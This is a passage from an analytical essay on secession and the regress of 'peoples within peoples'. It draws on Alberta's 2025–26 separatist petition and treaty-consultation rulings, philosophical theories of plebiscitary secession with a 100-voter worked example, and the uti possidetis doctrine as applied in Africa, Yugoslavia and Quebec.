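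Provincial boundaries have caused these hunters little trouble. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a man from a Saskatchewan reserve who had killed a moose in Alberta, and it held that provincial boundaries do not divide treaty areas. To assess the likely effect of an international border, Feasby looked at the existing border with the United States, which separates three Blackfoot nations in Alberta from a fourth in Montana. Witnesses described difficulty taking ceremonial items across it.

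Some of the obstruction would come from Canada. For at least three decades federal lawyers have argued in court that Aboriginal and treaty rights do not override the country's control over who enters. Sylvestre pointed out that the Supreme Court had let Indigenous people from outside Canada exercise rights inside it. Feasby replied that the court had not decided whether border officers could turn them away. Canada and Alberta could agree to keep the border open for First Nations, but he considered this a poor substitute for a constitutional right that people can enforce in their own courts. The United States still lets First Nations people born in Canada enter under the Jay Treaty, its 1794 treaty with Britain. Canada maintains that the War of 1812 ended that treaty.

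Feasby called Western Canada "a constitutional palimpsest", a page that someone has written over without erasing the earlier text. Governments and First Nations drew the treaty boundaries first, and the straight provincial lines came later. He considered neither set more important.

Treaty 8 complicates the regress, which assumes that smaller units fit inside larger ones, because the treaty territory extends beyond Alberta into Saskatchewan, British Columbia and the Northwest Territories. Even if every First Nation in Alberta agreed to independence, treaty partners outside the province would not have been asked. Lindberg's evidence was that Cree law requires anyone taking legal action on a treaty to consider the whole treaty territory. If so, Alberta also needs consent from beyond its own borders.

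### Bill 14 and the Athabasca ruling

The day before Feasby ruled, the Alberta government introduced Bill 14, which removed the ban on proposals that contravene constitutional rights and the electoral officer's power to refer such proposals to a court. The bill would also have ended Feasby's case. He gave his reasons anyway, and wrote that changing the law to cut off the proceeding was contrary to the rule of law. The electoral officer rejected Sylvestre's petition on 8 December. Bill 14 took effect on 11 December, and Sylvestre applied again that day with slightly different wording. The electoral officer issued the new petition on 2 January 2026.

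The Athabasca Chipewyan and three Blackfoot nations went to court. In May, Justice Shaina Leonard quashed the electoral officer's decision on three grounds. Nigel Bankes, in *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?*, a commentary written soon after the ruling, separates them:

1. Bill 14 allowed people with pending applications to start over. Sylvestre's application was no longer pending, because the electoral officer had already rejected it.
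2. The electoral officer approved nearly the same question without considering Feasby's findings, which made his decision unreasonable.
3. The Alberta government had a duty to consult the First Nations and had not done so.

Bankes points out that any opponent with standing could have won on the first ground. Only the third ground bears directly on nested peoples. Governments in Canada must consult when they know, or ought to know, of an Aboriginal or treaty right and are contemplating conduct that could harm it. The parties disagreed about when consultation had to happen. Jeremy Appel reports in *Court of King's Bench quashes separatist petition referendum; premier pledges to appeal* that Sylvestre's lawyer told the court, "Nobody's rights have been suspended," arguing that gathering signatures harms no one. A lawyer for the Blackfoot nations answered that consultation must come before a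 decision.

Leonard sided with the First Nations because Alberta's law requires the government to hold a referendum once a petition has enough signatures, and to implement the result if the answer is yes. Approving the petition therefore started a process that the government could not stop. She had no doubt that secession would affect the treaties, and she placed the duty to consult on the government, not the electoral officer. OKT Law (2026), a firm that practices Indigenous law, noted that she did not rule on whether Bill 14's version of the Act is constitutional.

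Siksika Nation, one of the successful nations, described the treaties in *Court Decision Reaffirms Protection of Treaty Rights* (2026) as agreements that provincial processes cannot set aside. This goes beyond Leonard's ruling, in which she required Alberta to talk to the First Nations before going ahead but did not say that their refusal would stop it.

### The appeal and the vote of October 2026

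Danielle Smith, Alberta's premier, called the ruling "anti-democratic". Her government had filed its appeal by 12 June (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta files appeal on court decision to throw out separatist referendum petition*). The petition's organizers needed roughly 178,000 signatures and claimed almost 302,000.

The government also asked for a stay, which would suspend the ruling during the appeal. Justice Alice Woolley heard arguments on 18 June and reserved her decision. Farrell (2026) reported in *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition* that she was uneasy about Leonard's reading of the Bill 14 changes. This reading concerns only the first ground, so the appeal judges could share her concern and still leave the duty to consult in place. Hunt (2026) reported in *We think there were errors made in law* that on 24 October Smith was resisting opposition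 calls to drop the case and said the appeal would go ahead.

Alberta's government could still call a vote after the petition was quashed, because the Referendum Act does not require a petition. In May, Bankes reported talk that Smith would do so, and he thought such a vote would be about as open to challenge for lack of consultation as the petition was. But Leonard's reasoning relied on a process that bound the government to act, so I think it applies less well to a vote whose result the government could ignore.

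In the vote on 19 October 2026, about 76% of Alberta's voters chose to remain in Canada, according to unofficial figures. The Globe and Mail reportedly found a share of about 95% at 61 polling stations on First Nations reserves and Métis settlements. Both figures are provisional, and the second is an imperfect measure of Indigenous opinion because many Indigenous Albertans live and vote in cities, and it doesn't show how many residents didn't vote. Still, a gap of almost 20 points would fit the position that First Nations took in court. Because both groups of voters preferred Canada, nobody had to decide whether a refusal on the reserves would have counted against a Yes from the province.

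### Quebec after the October 2026 election

Quebec may face that decision before Alberta does. Without a majority, the Parti Québécois would need support from other parties to pass a law for the referendum it has promised. The 1998 opinion and the Clarity Act would apply to any such vote, but Alberta's petition law would not.

Whether Quebec must consult the Cree and Inuit before it holds a referendum remains open. The 1998 judges expected these peoples' interests to come up afterward, in the negotiations. But Feasby noted that the 1998 opinion came before the Supreme Court's leading case on the duty to consult, decided in 2004, and so offers no guidance on the point. Leonard's answer may not apply to Quebec, because a Quebec government could call a vote that left it free to decide what to do next.

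### Consent as a stopping rule

This rule's great advantage is that nobody has to define a people. A judge can find out whether a group holds a treaty much more easily than whether it has a distinct culture and a will to preserve it. The rule also ends the regress quickly, since a village or suburb with no treaty has no separate claim.

That is also its main weakness, because a treaty shows that a group once dealt with a government, not how strong the group's claim is. Canada made the Numbered Treaties because it wanted First Nations to consent to settlement. A people whose land no government wanted at the time might have no treaty. If Quebec had held its referendum in 1970, the Cree would have had the same homeland and language as in 1995, but no agreement to invoke. Since 1982 the constitution has also protected Aboriginal rights that do not come from treaties, and governments must consult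 even about rights that a group has not yet proved. A group without a treaty could therefore claim consultation, but it could not argue that secession replaced its treaty partner.

Minorities with ordinary constitutional rights are in a different position. Feasby found that independence would contravene the language rights of Alberta's French speakers and every Albertan's rights to vote and move within Canada. Most of these rights belong to individuals, so if secession required the consent of everyone who held them, a single voter could block it. A consent rule needs a group that can give or refuse consent collectively, and French speakers in Alberta or English speakers in Montreal have no treaty body to do this for them.

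The courts have not established a right to refuse, even for treaty holders. A government that consults properly may still proceed over objections, and Canadian law allows governments to justify some infringements of treaty rights. Feasby left open whether a vote for independence, or the terms negotiated after it, could justify this infringement. When Sylvestre complained that First Nations were claiming a veto, Feasby replied that he had not decided whether they had one. He said only that nobody could reasonably object to their having an important voice.

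If the courts went further and required consent, a First Nation might block independence for the whole province, which would let a small population overrule a much larger one. A milder rule would let Alberta secede but allow each First Nation to keep its own land in Canada. If that land meant the treaty areas, little of Alberta would be left to secede. If it meant only the reserves, they would become Canadian territory surrounded by a foreign country. The Kainai Nation, whose reserve is in southern Alberta, raised this possibility in Feasby's court. It feared a return to something like the pass system, under which its members needed written permission to leave the reserve until the early 1950s. Feasby declined to consider the scenario but added that he was not implying that Alberta is indivisible.

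The question of whose consent counts arises again among the treaty holders. In the case Feasby heard, the court had ordered that notice for Treaty 7 go to an association of chiefs that the three Blackfoot nations had left. Those nations learned of the case late and appeared on the first morning of the hearing to ask to be heard themselves. If Alberta sought consent under Treaty 7, it would first have to know whether to ask the association, each First Nation or the Blackfoot together.

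No Canadian court has said whether one community may refuse when its nation consents. Feasby's comparison with contracts suggests the answer depends on who signed. Many First Nations are parties to the Numbered Treaties, so one of them could plausibly refuse a new partner for itself. The Grand Council signed the James Bay Agreement for all the Cree, so a single Cree community would have a much weaker case. Two villages equally opposed to leaving Canada could then have different rights because of how officials arranged the signatures.

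## How the regress arises, step by step

Most defenders of self-determination base the right on something more common than a treaty, such as a shared way of life or a majority that wants to leave. Small groups can have these as easily as large ones, and sometimes more easily, since the people of a valley are more likely to agree about their future than the people of a whole country.

### The argument

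Suppose the leaders of a region say that its people may decide their own political status, and someone asks why. Whatever reason they give, the leaders of a valley inside the region can use it in the following argument:

1. The region may decide its own status because it has a certain feature.
2. The valley has the same feature.
3. We must treat like cases alike. If the feature justifies the region's claim, it also justifies the valley's, unless there is some other relevant difference between them.
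4. The valley may therefore decide its own status.

A village can then repeat the argument with the valley in the region's place.

The third premise turns a claim about one group into a rule for every group of the same kind. The region's leaders can still look for a relevant difference between the region and the valley, or base their claim on a feature that the valley lacks. Every stopping rule is an attempt to do one or the other. Under the Canadian consent rule the feature is a treaty, which most villages lack, so the second premise is false for them.

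The argument shows that the two claims are either both valid or both invalid, but not which. Someone who is sure of the region's right can conclude that the valley has it too, but someone who finds it absurd for a village to choose its country can conclude that the region never had the right, or at least not for the reason its leaders gave.

How far down the regress goes depends on the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* calls a theory "plebiscitary" if it lets a majority in part of a state form its own state, even if its members have suffered no injustice and share no culture. Luque (2020), in *The “Who”*, examines several such theories, including Daniel Philpott's, which grants a right of self-determination to any group in a defined territory that wants to govern itself more independently. Philpott thinks it pointless to ask which traits define such a group, because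 we recognize one when it campaigns or takes up arms for independence. On this view the feature is the wish for more independence, and a village where most people want to secede has it as plainly as a nation does.

David Copp, another philosopher in this tradition, proposes a narrower feature. He gives the right to "territorial-political societies", populations that occupy a territory, want a state and belong to one social network, in which people find their friends, spouses and coworkers. Luque replies that on a narrow reading only families and neighborhoods form such networks, and on a wide reading all of Spain does. Copp needs a reading that includes Catalonia and excludes Spain, but he offers no test that would give him one. The same reply applies to any feature that comes in degrees, because such a feature is rarely present at only one level.

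### Lincoln, Jennings and Beran

Abraham Lincoln used the argument against secession when he became president of the United States in March 1861, after several Southern states had declared that they were leaving the Union in a dispute over slavery. In his *First Inaugural Address*, he warned that a minority which secedes rather than accept defeat sets a precedent that will "divide and ruin" it in turn. He asked what would stop part of a new confederacy from seceding a year or two later, just as the Southern states now claimed to secede from the Union. He called secession "the essence of anarchy". In a message to Congress that July, quoted in the National Park Service's *Secession Equals Anarchy*, he called it a principle of disintegration on which no government could endure.

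Lincoln predicted that further secessions would follow, but they might not. A confederacy could hold together because its members agree, or because its army stops anyone from leaving. The point about consistency is stronger, since the confederacy's leaders could not object to a further secession without undermining the case for their own.

Even that point applies only to groups that leave because they lost a political dispute. Lincoln accepted that revolution might be justified if a majority took away a minority's clearly written constitutional right. A group that left for that reason would set a much narrower precedent, since only groups with a similar grievance could follow it.

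Lincoln's alternative to secession was rule by a majority under constitutional limits, which he called the only true sovereign of a free people. Secessionists could point to majorities in their own states, though these left out the enslaved people who lived there. Majority rule could not settle which majority counted, so Lincoln turned to law and history to explain why it was the majority of the whole Union. He argued that the Union was older than the Constitution and perpetual, and that even if it were only a contract, all the parties would have to agree to end it.

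In 1956 the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings centered his criticism of Woodrow Wilson's doctrine of self-determination on this gap. Letting the people decide sounded reasonable, he wrote, but he thought it was ridiculous because "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". Wilson's secretary of state, Robert Lansing, had wondered whether the president meant a race, a territorial area or a community.

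Legal scholar Anthony Whelan's *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (1994) shows what this meant in practice after the First World War. In Schleswig, between Germany and Denmark, small units voted separately and the new border followed their choices. The Czechs, however, received a state that included many border areas with German majorities. Whelan sees the difficulty mainly as one of drawing lines, because the same community can become a people or a minority depending on where the line goes.

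Lincoln worried that one secession might lead to others by ever smaller units, which is the downward problem. Jennings worried that before any vote, someone has to decide who may take part in it, which is the upward problem.

The philosopher Harry Beran accepted the downward regress and tried to turn it into a method. His *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984) starts from individuals. As Webb (2006) summarizes the reasoning in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, people govern themselves, so only their own consent can make them members of an association, and a state is an association. Political divisions are therefore unjust unless they reflect people's willingness to live together, and if most of a group wants to leave, others should normally let it go. According to Pavlović, in *Plebiscitary Theory of Secession*, Beran also required a new state to grant the same right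 to any group that wants to leave it, which made the third premise of the valley's argument a condition of his theory.

Luque quotes a fuller version of the method from 1998. A separatist movement chooses a territory and calls a referendum there. If a majority votes to leave, the territory may secede. People inside it who disagree can then hold a vote in their own area and, if they win, become independent or stay with the original state. The votes may continue until they reach a single community, which Beran defines as one not made up of several communities. In *Recursive secession of trapped minorities*, the political scientist Aleksandar Pavković uses the term "recursive secession" for real attempts of this kind, such as the Serb Krajina's attempt to leave Croatia while Croatia was leaving Yugoslavia.

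Critics of plebiscitary theories call the prospect of ever smaller secessions the domino effect, and defenders reply that most small groups could not run a state. Beran argued, following the philosopher David Gauthier, that repeated votes maximize the number of people who live in a political association that they and its other members want.

Webb objects to the starting point. Parents cannot end their duties to a child by withdrawing consent, so consent is not the source of every obligation, and duties to a state may be another exception. Even if Beran is right that only my own consent can make me a member of a state, it is hard to see why my neighbors' votes should take me into a new one. Majority rule is then a compromise, as Philpott acknowledges in calling it the "next-best alternative" when a territory is not unanimous.

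### An example with 100 voters

A small example shows how much repeated votes can achieve. A province has 100 voters in four districts, and each voter wants either to leave the country or to stay in it:

| District | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 16 |
| Whole province | 56 | 44 |

A dissenter is a voter who ends up under a state he or she voted against. The number of dissenters depends on who votes together:

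| Voting units | Result | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| The whole province | Everyone leaves | 44 |
| Each district | A and B leave, C and D stay | 6 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 28 |
| Each district, with C split into towns that vote 7–1 and 1–11 | A, B and the first town leave, D and the second town stay | 6 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 22 |
| Each voter | Each voter gets the state he or she chose | 0 |

The number falls at each step, and it can never rise when a unit splits. To see why, take any part of the province, with some number of leavers and some number of stayers. Its minority is the smaller of the two numbers, so it is no larger than either. If we add up the minorities of all the parts, the sum cannot exceed the total number of leavers, and it cannot exceed the total number of stayers. So it cannot exceed the smaller of those totals, which is the minority of the whole. With *l* for leavers and *s* for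 stayers in each part:

min(*l*₁, *s*₁) + min(*l*₂, *s*₂) + … ≤ min(*l*₁ + *l*₂ + …, *s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

The number of dissenters falls only because some districts vote differently from the province as a whole. District A leaves whether it votes alone or with the province, so its 6 stayers are dissenters either way. District D changes sides when it votes alone, which cuts its dissenters from 16 to 4, a drop equal to its margin of 12. District C's margin of 4 accounts for the rest of the total drop from 44 to 28.

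Splitting achieves nothing if no part changes sides. If C's two towns had each voted 4–6, both would have stayed, and C would still have had 8 dissenters. Both versions of C have the same number of people who disagree with their neighbors, and differ only in where those people live.

The chain of splits has to end. Each split adds one unit, and there cannot be more units than voters, so a province of 100 voters can split at most 99 times. Lincoln's "anarchy" is therefore finite, but it can continue until no two voters share a state.

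Majority rule gives no reason to stop dividing while anyone dissents, because even a lone dissenter is a unit with a majority, of one, for the other side. Beran stops at the single community, but his own arguments do not support stopping there. Splitting a community can serve individual consent, or the aim of giving as many people as possible the state they want, just as well as separating one community from another. Beran needs some other reason to protect communities, and a defender of the region could try to use the same reason to protect the region.

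The inequality also assumes that voters' preferences don't depend on where the borders are drawn. Suppose 10 of A's 24 leavers want independence only if D, with its power stations, comes too. Once D has opted out, A votes 16–14 to stay. Something like this could have happened in Quebec if the Cree had kept their land, and its dams, in Canada, since some voters might have wanted independence only for the whole province.

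### Where the lines go

Splitting units never adds dissenters, but redrawing them can. There are three ways to group the four districts into pairs:

| Pairs | Result | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | A and B leave (44–16), C and D stay (12–28) | 28 |
| A with C, B with D | A and C leave (32–18), B and D stay (24–26) | 42 |
| A with D, B with C | Everyone leaves (28–22 in both) | 44 |

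C leaves if it votes with A and stays if it votes with D, although nobody in C changes their mind. B voted 2 to 1 to leave, but it stays if it votes with D. Each result correctly applies majority rule.

In Beran's method the separatist movement draws the first territory, so it can choose the largest one where it expects to win, which here is the whole province. Opponents in C and D can then call a vote and return to the country, and the town in C that voted 7–1 can leave again. If everyone uses these rights, the process ends at 22 dissenters wherever the separatists drew the first line. But if the opponents cannot form an area where they are the majority, the separatists' line is final, and the only vote is among the people they chose to include. Luque expects this to be the usual outcome in Western countries, where supporters and opponents of independence mostly live among each other.

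### Who decides who votes

A neutral body could draw the lines instead, but someone would have to appoint it. The other democratic option is to vote on the method. Suppose all 56 leavers prefer one vote for the whole province, because it takes everyone out, and all 44 stayers prefer district votes, because those keep C and D in. If the province decides the method as one unit, the single vote wins 56–44. If each district decides for itself, C and D choose district votes. The voters are now divided, just as before, over how to vote on the method.

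The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. He argued that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it cannot settle the "logically prior" matter of who belongs to the group (quoted in Arrhenius 2004, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*). Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes the regress that follows if a group tries to settle membership democratically. A democratic body needs a rule about who may take part. If a second democratic body chooses that rule, it needs a rule of its own, and so on.

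This regress has no last stage, unlike the downward one, which can't go below a single person. One can always ask who chose the voters for the previous vote. In practice people stop asking, usually because a state already exists and its government has decided who votes.

The two regresses meet in a case like Catalonia's. Luque imagines that 51% of Catalans want independence while 90% of Spaniards, including some Catalans, oppose it, so each side can claim a majority. Christopher Wellman, a philosopher who defends the plebiscitary view, would count only the votes in the territory that wants to leave, because otherwise 1% of its people could force the other 99% to remain. Philpott adds that letting one group vote on another's self-government makes a "mockery" of the idea. Luque answers that this assumes Catalans and Spaniards are two groups for this purpose, which is the point in dispute. The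 Cree made Philpott's point against Quebec, as Quebec's separatists did against Canada.

Some philosophers avoid the question of where to draw the boundary by including everyone. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everybody whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. In a world as connected as ours, nearly everyone would then vote on nearly everything, and Goodin proposed looking for workable arrangements that come close to this. Arash Abizadeh argues that people should have a say in how a state coerces them, and that a border coerces the foreigners it keeps out as well as the citizens inside. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), he concludes that the demos, the body of people entitled to rule themselves, is unbounded in principle, and that democrats should stop looking for a people that exists before politics.

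These answers end the upward regress, because if everyone belongs, nobody has to vote on who belongs. But they make the downward problem worse, because a very large electorate can leave most of a small territory's people under a state they rejected. If the rest of the country outvoted the province in the example and kept it in, 56 of the province's 100 voters would be dissenters, more than under any of the groupings above. Luque expects that few secessions would pass if all the citizens of the existing state could vote. The philosopher Allen Buchanan raised the same point as an objection to Copp, whose principle of equal respect seemed to him to call for a worldwide referendum on boundaries.

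Miller doubts that an interest in a decision gives anyone a right to take part in it. Job applicants have a great deal at stake and can demand fair consideration, but they do not sit on the selection committee. By this reasoning, Spaniards could insist that Catalans take their interests into account, but those interests would not entitle them to a vote on Catalan independence.

Miller thinks it more plausible to include everyone whose lives a government's laws actually shape. But he points out that this principle works only once we know which territory the government controls, which is what a dispute over secession is about. He separates three matters that a vote on secession mixes together: where a decision applies, who takes part in it, and which subjects it covers. He proposes favoring units in which people are likely to treat one another as political equals and feel some solidarity. This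 often supports existing states, though he allows that it can also support changing them. Applying his proposal requires predicting how people will behave after the line is drawn, and the two sides in a referendum campaign will seldom agree on that prediction.

Luque concludes that no group gets a unilateral right to secede merely by wanting to. The existing state must still address the reasons behind the demand, which is close to the duty to negotiate that Canada's Supreme Court found in 1998. He accepts that his argument also counts against the borders of existing states, since nobody drew those democratically either. The valley's leaders can therefore use it against the region, and the region's leaders can use it against the country.

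### Groups that overlap

In the downward problem, each unit lies wholly inside a larger one. But some groups share members or land although neither contains the other, as Treaty 8 and the province of Alberta do. Suppose that B and C share a language, and C and D share a river and a long history of self-government. If B and C vote together, C leaves, by 28 votes to 22. If C and D vote together, C stays, by 28 to 12. Neither group is inside the other, so a rule that favors the smaller or the larger unit could only compare their sizes.

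The obvious remedy is to let C vote alone, which would keep it in by 12 to 8, but this gives the decision to a part of each group, and both groups may regard C as part of themselves. If a people's right to decide covers all its members and land, neither group has to accept being divided. The remedy also requires C to have an identifiable territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nations are seldom sorted into separate regions of a state and often claim the same territory, so the shared part may be a whole city, including every street in it.

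Beran and Philpott both require a group that wants to secede to live together in one area. Luque argues that this requirement is not neutral. After a Catalan secession, people who wanted to remain in Spain might live all over Catalonia and so fail to meet it. But the area where they lived would be continuous with the rest of Spain. They would count as scattered only because the separatists had drawn a line around Catalonia and looked for concentrations inside it.

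Including everyone with an interest in a decision produces another kind of overlap, because each decision affects different people. Frederick Whelan and the political scientist Robert Dahl both objected that every decision would need a different electorate. Arrhenius replies that this defeats the principle only as a working procedure. It can still be an ideal against which to judge real institutions, just as a utilitarian can aim at the greatest welfare without calculating it before every act. He gives the example of an American referendum that places a nuclear test where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. By that ideal, the vote is wrong because the people it harms had no part in it. The ideal is less help with secession, because the Catalan who wants to leave and the Spaniard who wants Catalonia to stay both have a great deal at stake.

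Overlap also makes the last row of the 100-voter example hard to put into practice. The number of dissenters falls to zero when each voter chooses a state, but states govern land, and the 24 leavers and 6 stayers of district A may live in the same apartment buildings. Giving them all what they voted for would then require two governments to govern different parts of the same building.

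## Stopping at inherited boundaries

States govern land, so whoever creates a new one has to say where its land ends. International lawyers usually answer by pointing to lines that are already on the map. Under uti possidetis (Latin for "as you possess"), a new state takes over the boundaries that its territory had before independence. The rule works as a procedure:

1. Fix a date, normally the day of independence.
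2. Find the highest internal boundary around the new state's territory on that date, such as the limits of a colony, a province or a republic in a federation.
3. Treat that line as an international frontier, which only the states on either side of it can move, by agreement.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide who is a people, what the inhabitants want or how the boundary came to be where it is. The region is a province, so its boundary becomes an international border. The valley has at most a municipal boundary, which doesn't count. In the province of 100 voters, all four districts leave together, with 44 dissenters. If an earlier government had drawn the provincial boundary around districts A and B alone, the same opinions would have produced 28 dissenters.

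### From Spanish America to Africa

*Drawing a Better Line* (Ratner, 1996) traces the phrase to an order of the Roman praetor, the magistrate in charge of lawsuits. The order forbade both sides in a land dispute to use force against the current occupier, unless the occupier had gained the land by force, by stealth or with the other side's permission. The modern rule has no such exception. *Post-Secession International Borders* (Radan, 2000) explains that later lawyers used the phrase for a rule of war, under which each side kept what it held when the fighting stopped unless the peace treaty provided otherwise.

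In the early nineteenth century the former Spanish colonies of Latin America turned the principle of uti possidetis into a rule that each newly independent state would keep the territory its colony had possessed. They usually used the boundaries of 1810, but Guatemala and Honduras agreed in 1930 to use those of 1821. The two states still disagreed about what it meant to possess land. Honduras relied on the boundaries in Spanish legal documents, and Guatemala on the areas each colony had actually administered. In 1933 the arbitrators followed actual control along one stretch of the border.

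The level of the boundary could change too. Gran Colombia broke up into Venezuela, Colombia and Ecuador, and the United Provinces of Central America into five states. Once a new state breaks up, the next boundaries down become the highest ones. So the rule stops the regress on any one date, but it doesn't prevent another breakup later.

In 1958 a conference of African peoples in Accra denounced the continent's colonial borders as artificial and called for their early abolition or adjustment. But in 1964 the Organization of African Unity resolved in Cairo that its members would respect the borders they had at independence. Morocco and Somalia refused to accept the resolution.

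The leading judgment came from a dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, two former French colonies that asked the International Court of Justice to settle their border according to the lines they had inherited. In December 1986 the judges ruled that a new state acquires its territory as it stands at the moment of independence, which they compared to a photograph. They acknowledged that this rule seems to conflict directly with self-determination. But they reasoned that African states had accepted colonial frontiers because they needed stability to survive and develop, and had interpreted self-determination accordingly.

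### The Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia

In August 1991, with Yugoslavia breaking apart, the European Community set up a commission of five senior constitutional judges to advise its peace conference. Robert Badinter, president of France's Constitutional Council, chaired it. Serbia asked the commission whether the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia, as one of Yugoslavia's constituent peoples, had the right to self-determination, and whether the boundaries between Serbia and those two republics were frontiers under international law.

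The Yugoslavia Peace Conference Arbitration Commission's *Opinion No. 2* (1992), dated 11 January, held that, whatever the circumstances, self-determination must not change the frontiers existing at independence unless the states concerned agree. The Serbs were entitled to minority rights, including recognition of their identity, and the republics might agree to let individual Serbs choose their nationality.

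Serbia had asked about the Serbs as a people, but the commission's reply called them "communities". LSE's *How the Badinter Commission on Yugoslavia laid the roots for Crimea's secession* (2015) treats this substitution as the critical step. If the judges had still considered the Serbs a people, the Serbs would have had the same kind of claim as the Croats.

The suggestion about nationality is more inventive. The French international lawyer Alain Pellet defended it in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*. Under it, people in Bosnia could declare themselves Serbs and still vote in local elections there, without any frontier having to move. This would partly solve the problem of neighbors who want different states, because two people in the same apartment building could hold different nationalities. But the police and the courts would still answer to one government, and the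 arrangement depended on agreements between republics that were at war or close to it.

In its third opinion, issued the same day, the commission held that the former internal boundaries become frontiers protected by international law unless the parties agree otherwise. It cited the 1986 judgment and Article 5 of the Yugoslav constitution, under which nobody could alter a republic's boundaries without its consent.

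On 16 December, almost four weeks before these opinions, the European Community's foreign ministers had invited the republics to apply for recognition within their existing borders. Woźnica (2025) argues that one cannot judge the commission's work apart from this political background.

The ministers' treatment of Kosovo also shows how much depends on the second step of the procedure. Kosovo, a province inside Serbia with a mostly Albanian population, declared independence in October 1991 and applied for recognition. The Community refused to consider the application because it had invited only republics to apply. Yet the paragraphs of Article 5 on which the commission relied protected the boundaries of the autonomous provinces in almost the same words as those of the republics. If a constitutional guarantee against boundary changes was a reason to turn an internal boundary into an international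 frontier, that reason applied to Kosovo too.

### The five jurists' opinion on Quebec

Later in 1992 a committee of Quebec's legislature received *The Territorial Integrity of Quebec* (Franck, Higgins and colleagues, 1992), the opinion on which the province's leaders would base their claim to its borders. It directly addressed the regress of peoples within peoples. Supporters of sovereignty argued that Quebecers had a right to independence because they were a people. Many of their opponents, including spokespersons for most of the Indigenous peoples, used the same argument against Quebec.

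The five jurists (Thomas Franck, Rosalyn Higgins, Alain Pellet, Malcolm Shaw and Christian Tomuschat) thought both sides were wrong to assume that self-determination implies a right to independence. Much as the Supreme Court of Canada would six years later, they held that self-determination always gives a community a part in deciding its own future, but includes a right to independence only for colonies and territories under foreign occupation. Quebecers therefore had no right to secede, and neither did the Cree or the English-speaking minority.

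This removes the first premise of the valley's argument, that the region has a right to leave, so the valley can't claim the same right by analogy. Quebec might still become independent, since the jurists regarded the existence of a state as a question of fact, not of law. They said the same of an Indigenous people that managed to establish a state of its own.

If neither side has a right, though, it is harder to see why Quebec should keep all its land. The jurists' main argument on this point doesn't depend on uti possidetis, which they called subsidiary. It has three parts:

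1. Before independence, the Canadian constitution protects the province's boundaries against any change that its legislature has not accepted.
2. After independence, international law protects the territory of every state.
3. Independence happens in an instant, so there is no period in between when neither protection applies.

A member of the legislature had objected that the jurists were leaving out the only part that interested anyone, "what we do in between". The jurists accepted that negotiations might take a long time but insisted that at any moment Quebec would be either a province or a state.

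The first part is the weakest. A province that left without Canada's agreement would be breaking the constitution whose protection it had relied on. Radan makes this objection about Yugoslavia, whose constitution guaranteed the republics' boundaries but also declared the country's territory indivisible. Republics that violated the second provision could hardly insist on the first. If Quebec left with Canada's agreement, the first part would hold, and Quebec could refuse to give up land. But Canada could then refuse to agree to secession, so the border would depend on what the two sides were prepared to trade.

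The jurists also rejected the argument that Quebec had received its northern lands in 1898 and 1912 on the unspoken condition that it stay in Canada. They thought this confused a transfer of governing powers with a private loan of property. If such a condition existed, it would also entitle Quebec to recover land in the northeast that it had lost in 1898. They warned that questioning the "territorial snapshot" taken at independence would put every state's borders in doubt.

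They treated the James Bay Agreement in the same way. In their view, independence would concentrate all the governments' powers in Quebec's hands, and the Cree would have no better reason to object than a property owner who lost access to the federal courts. The comparison overlooks the federal government's signature on the Agreement, and a fact of that kind was decisive in the Alberta treaty case of 2025. The comparison does follow from the rule, however, because under the rule it matters only who governs the land, not what they promised to get it.

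Since the jurists made independence a matter of fact, they had to say how much control a new government needs. Another scholar had suggested that if Canada held on to part of Quebec by force, the two sides would have to divide the province. The jurists disagreed. They held that Quebec's government needed effective control over the province as a whole, and they expected it to show less control in the far north, which was cold, remote and thinly populated. By this reasoning, Quebec would need to do less to become sovereign over the Cree and Inuit partly because there were so few of them.

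The jurists' main precedent, a 1930s judgment upholding Denmark's rule over all of Greenland, offers limited support here. They quoted the judges' remark that no other power had claimed the land, but Canada might well have claimed northern Quebec, and the Cree had asked it to.

The Quebec opinion's authority also has a narrower basis than its length suggests, because the opinion, the Badinter Commission and the 1986 judgment are not independent confirmations of the rule. The opinion cites the commission, which cites the judgment, and Pellet worked on all three. He argued Burkina Faso's side in the 1986 case, was a consultant to the commission, and wrote the first draft of the opinion. This doesn't show that he was wrong, and four eminent colleagues also signed the opinion.

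### Whether the rule applies outside colonies

The chain depends on how one reads the 1986 judgment. The Badinter Commission quoted the judges as calling uti possidetis a general principle, connected with independence "wherever it occurs". Its purpose was to protect new states from "fratricidal struggles". Radan points out that the commission ended the quotation mid-sentence, just before the judges described these struggles as "provoked by the challenging of frontiers following the withdrawal of the administering power". Elsewhere the judges connected the principle with "this form of decolonization". Radan concludes that they meant only that it applied to colonies everywhere, not just in Latin America.

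Shaw, one of the five jurists, had already defended the commission's reading. He argued that the judges did not need to discuss the principle's scope, since the two states had agreed to it, so they must have wanted to say something broader. Radan rejects this inference, and he seems to be right, since the judges could have wanted to extend a Latin American rule to Africa and no further.

Radan's next argument is less convincing. He says that in the colonies everyone accepted that colonial boundaries would become frontiers and disagreed only about where they ran, whereas in Yugoslavia everyone knew where the boundaries ran but disagreed about whether they should become frontiers. But by his own account, Morocco and Somalia rejected the colonial boundaries themselves.

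The Canadian government raised a different limit in 1997, arguing that the rule covers states that dissolve, like Yugoslavia, but not states that lose a province and carry on. This has some logic, because after a dissolution somebody has to govern every part of the old state, whereas if only Quebec left, Canada could go on governing whatever Quebec didn't take. But Yugoslavia is a poor example. In a later opinion, the commission dated the independence of Croatia and Slovenia to 8 October 1991 and the start of Yugoslavia's dissolution to 29 November. By those dates, as Radan notes, the two republics had seceded from a state that still existed.

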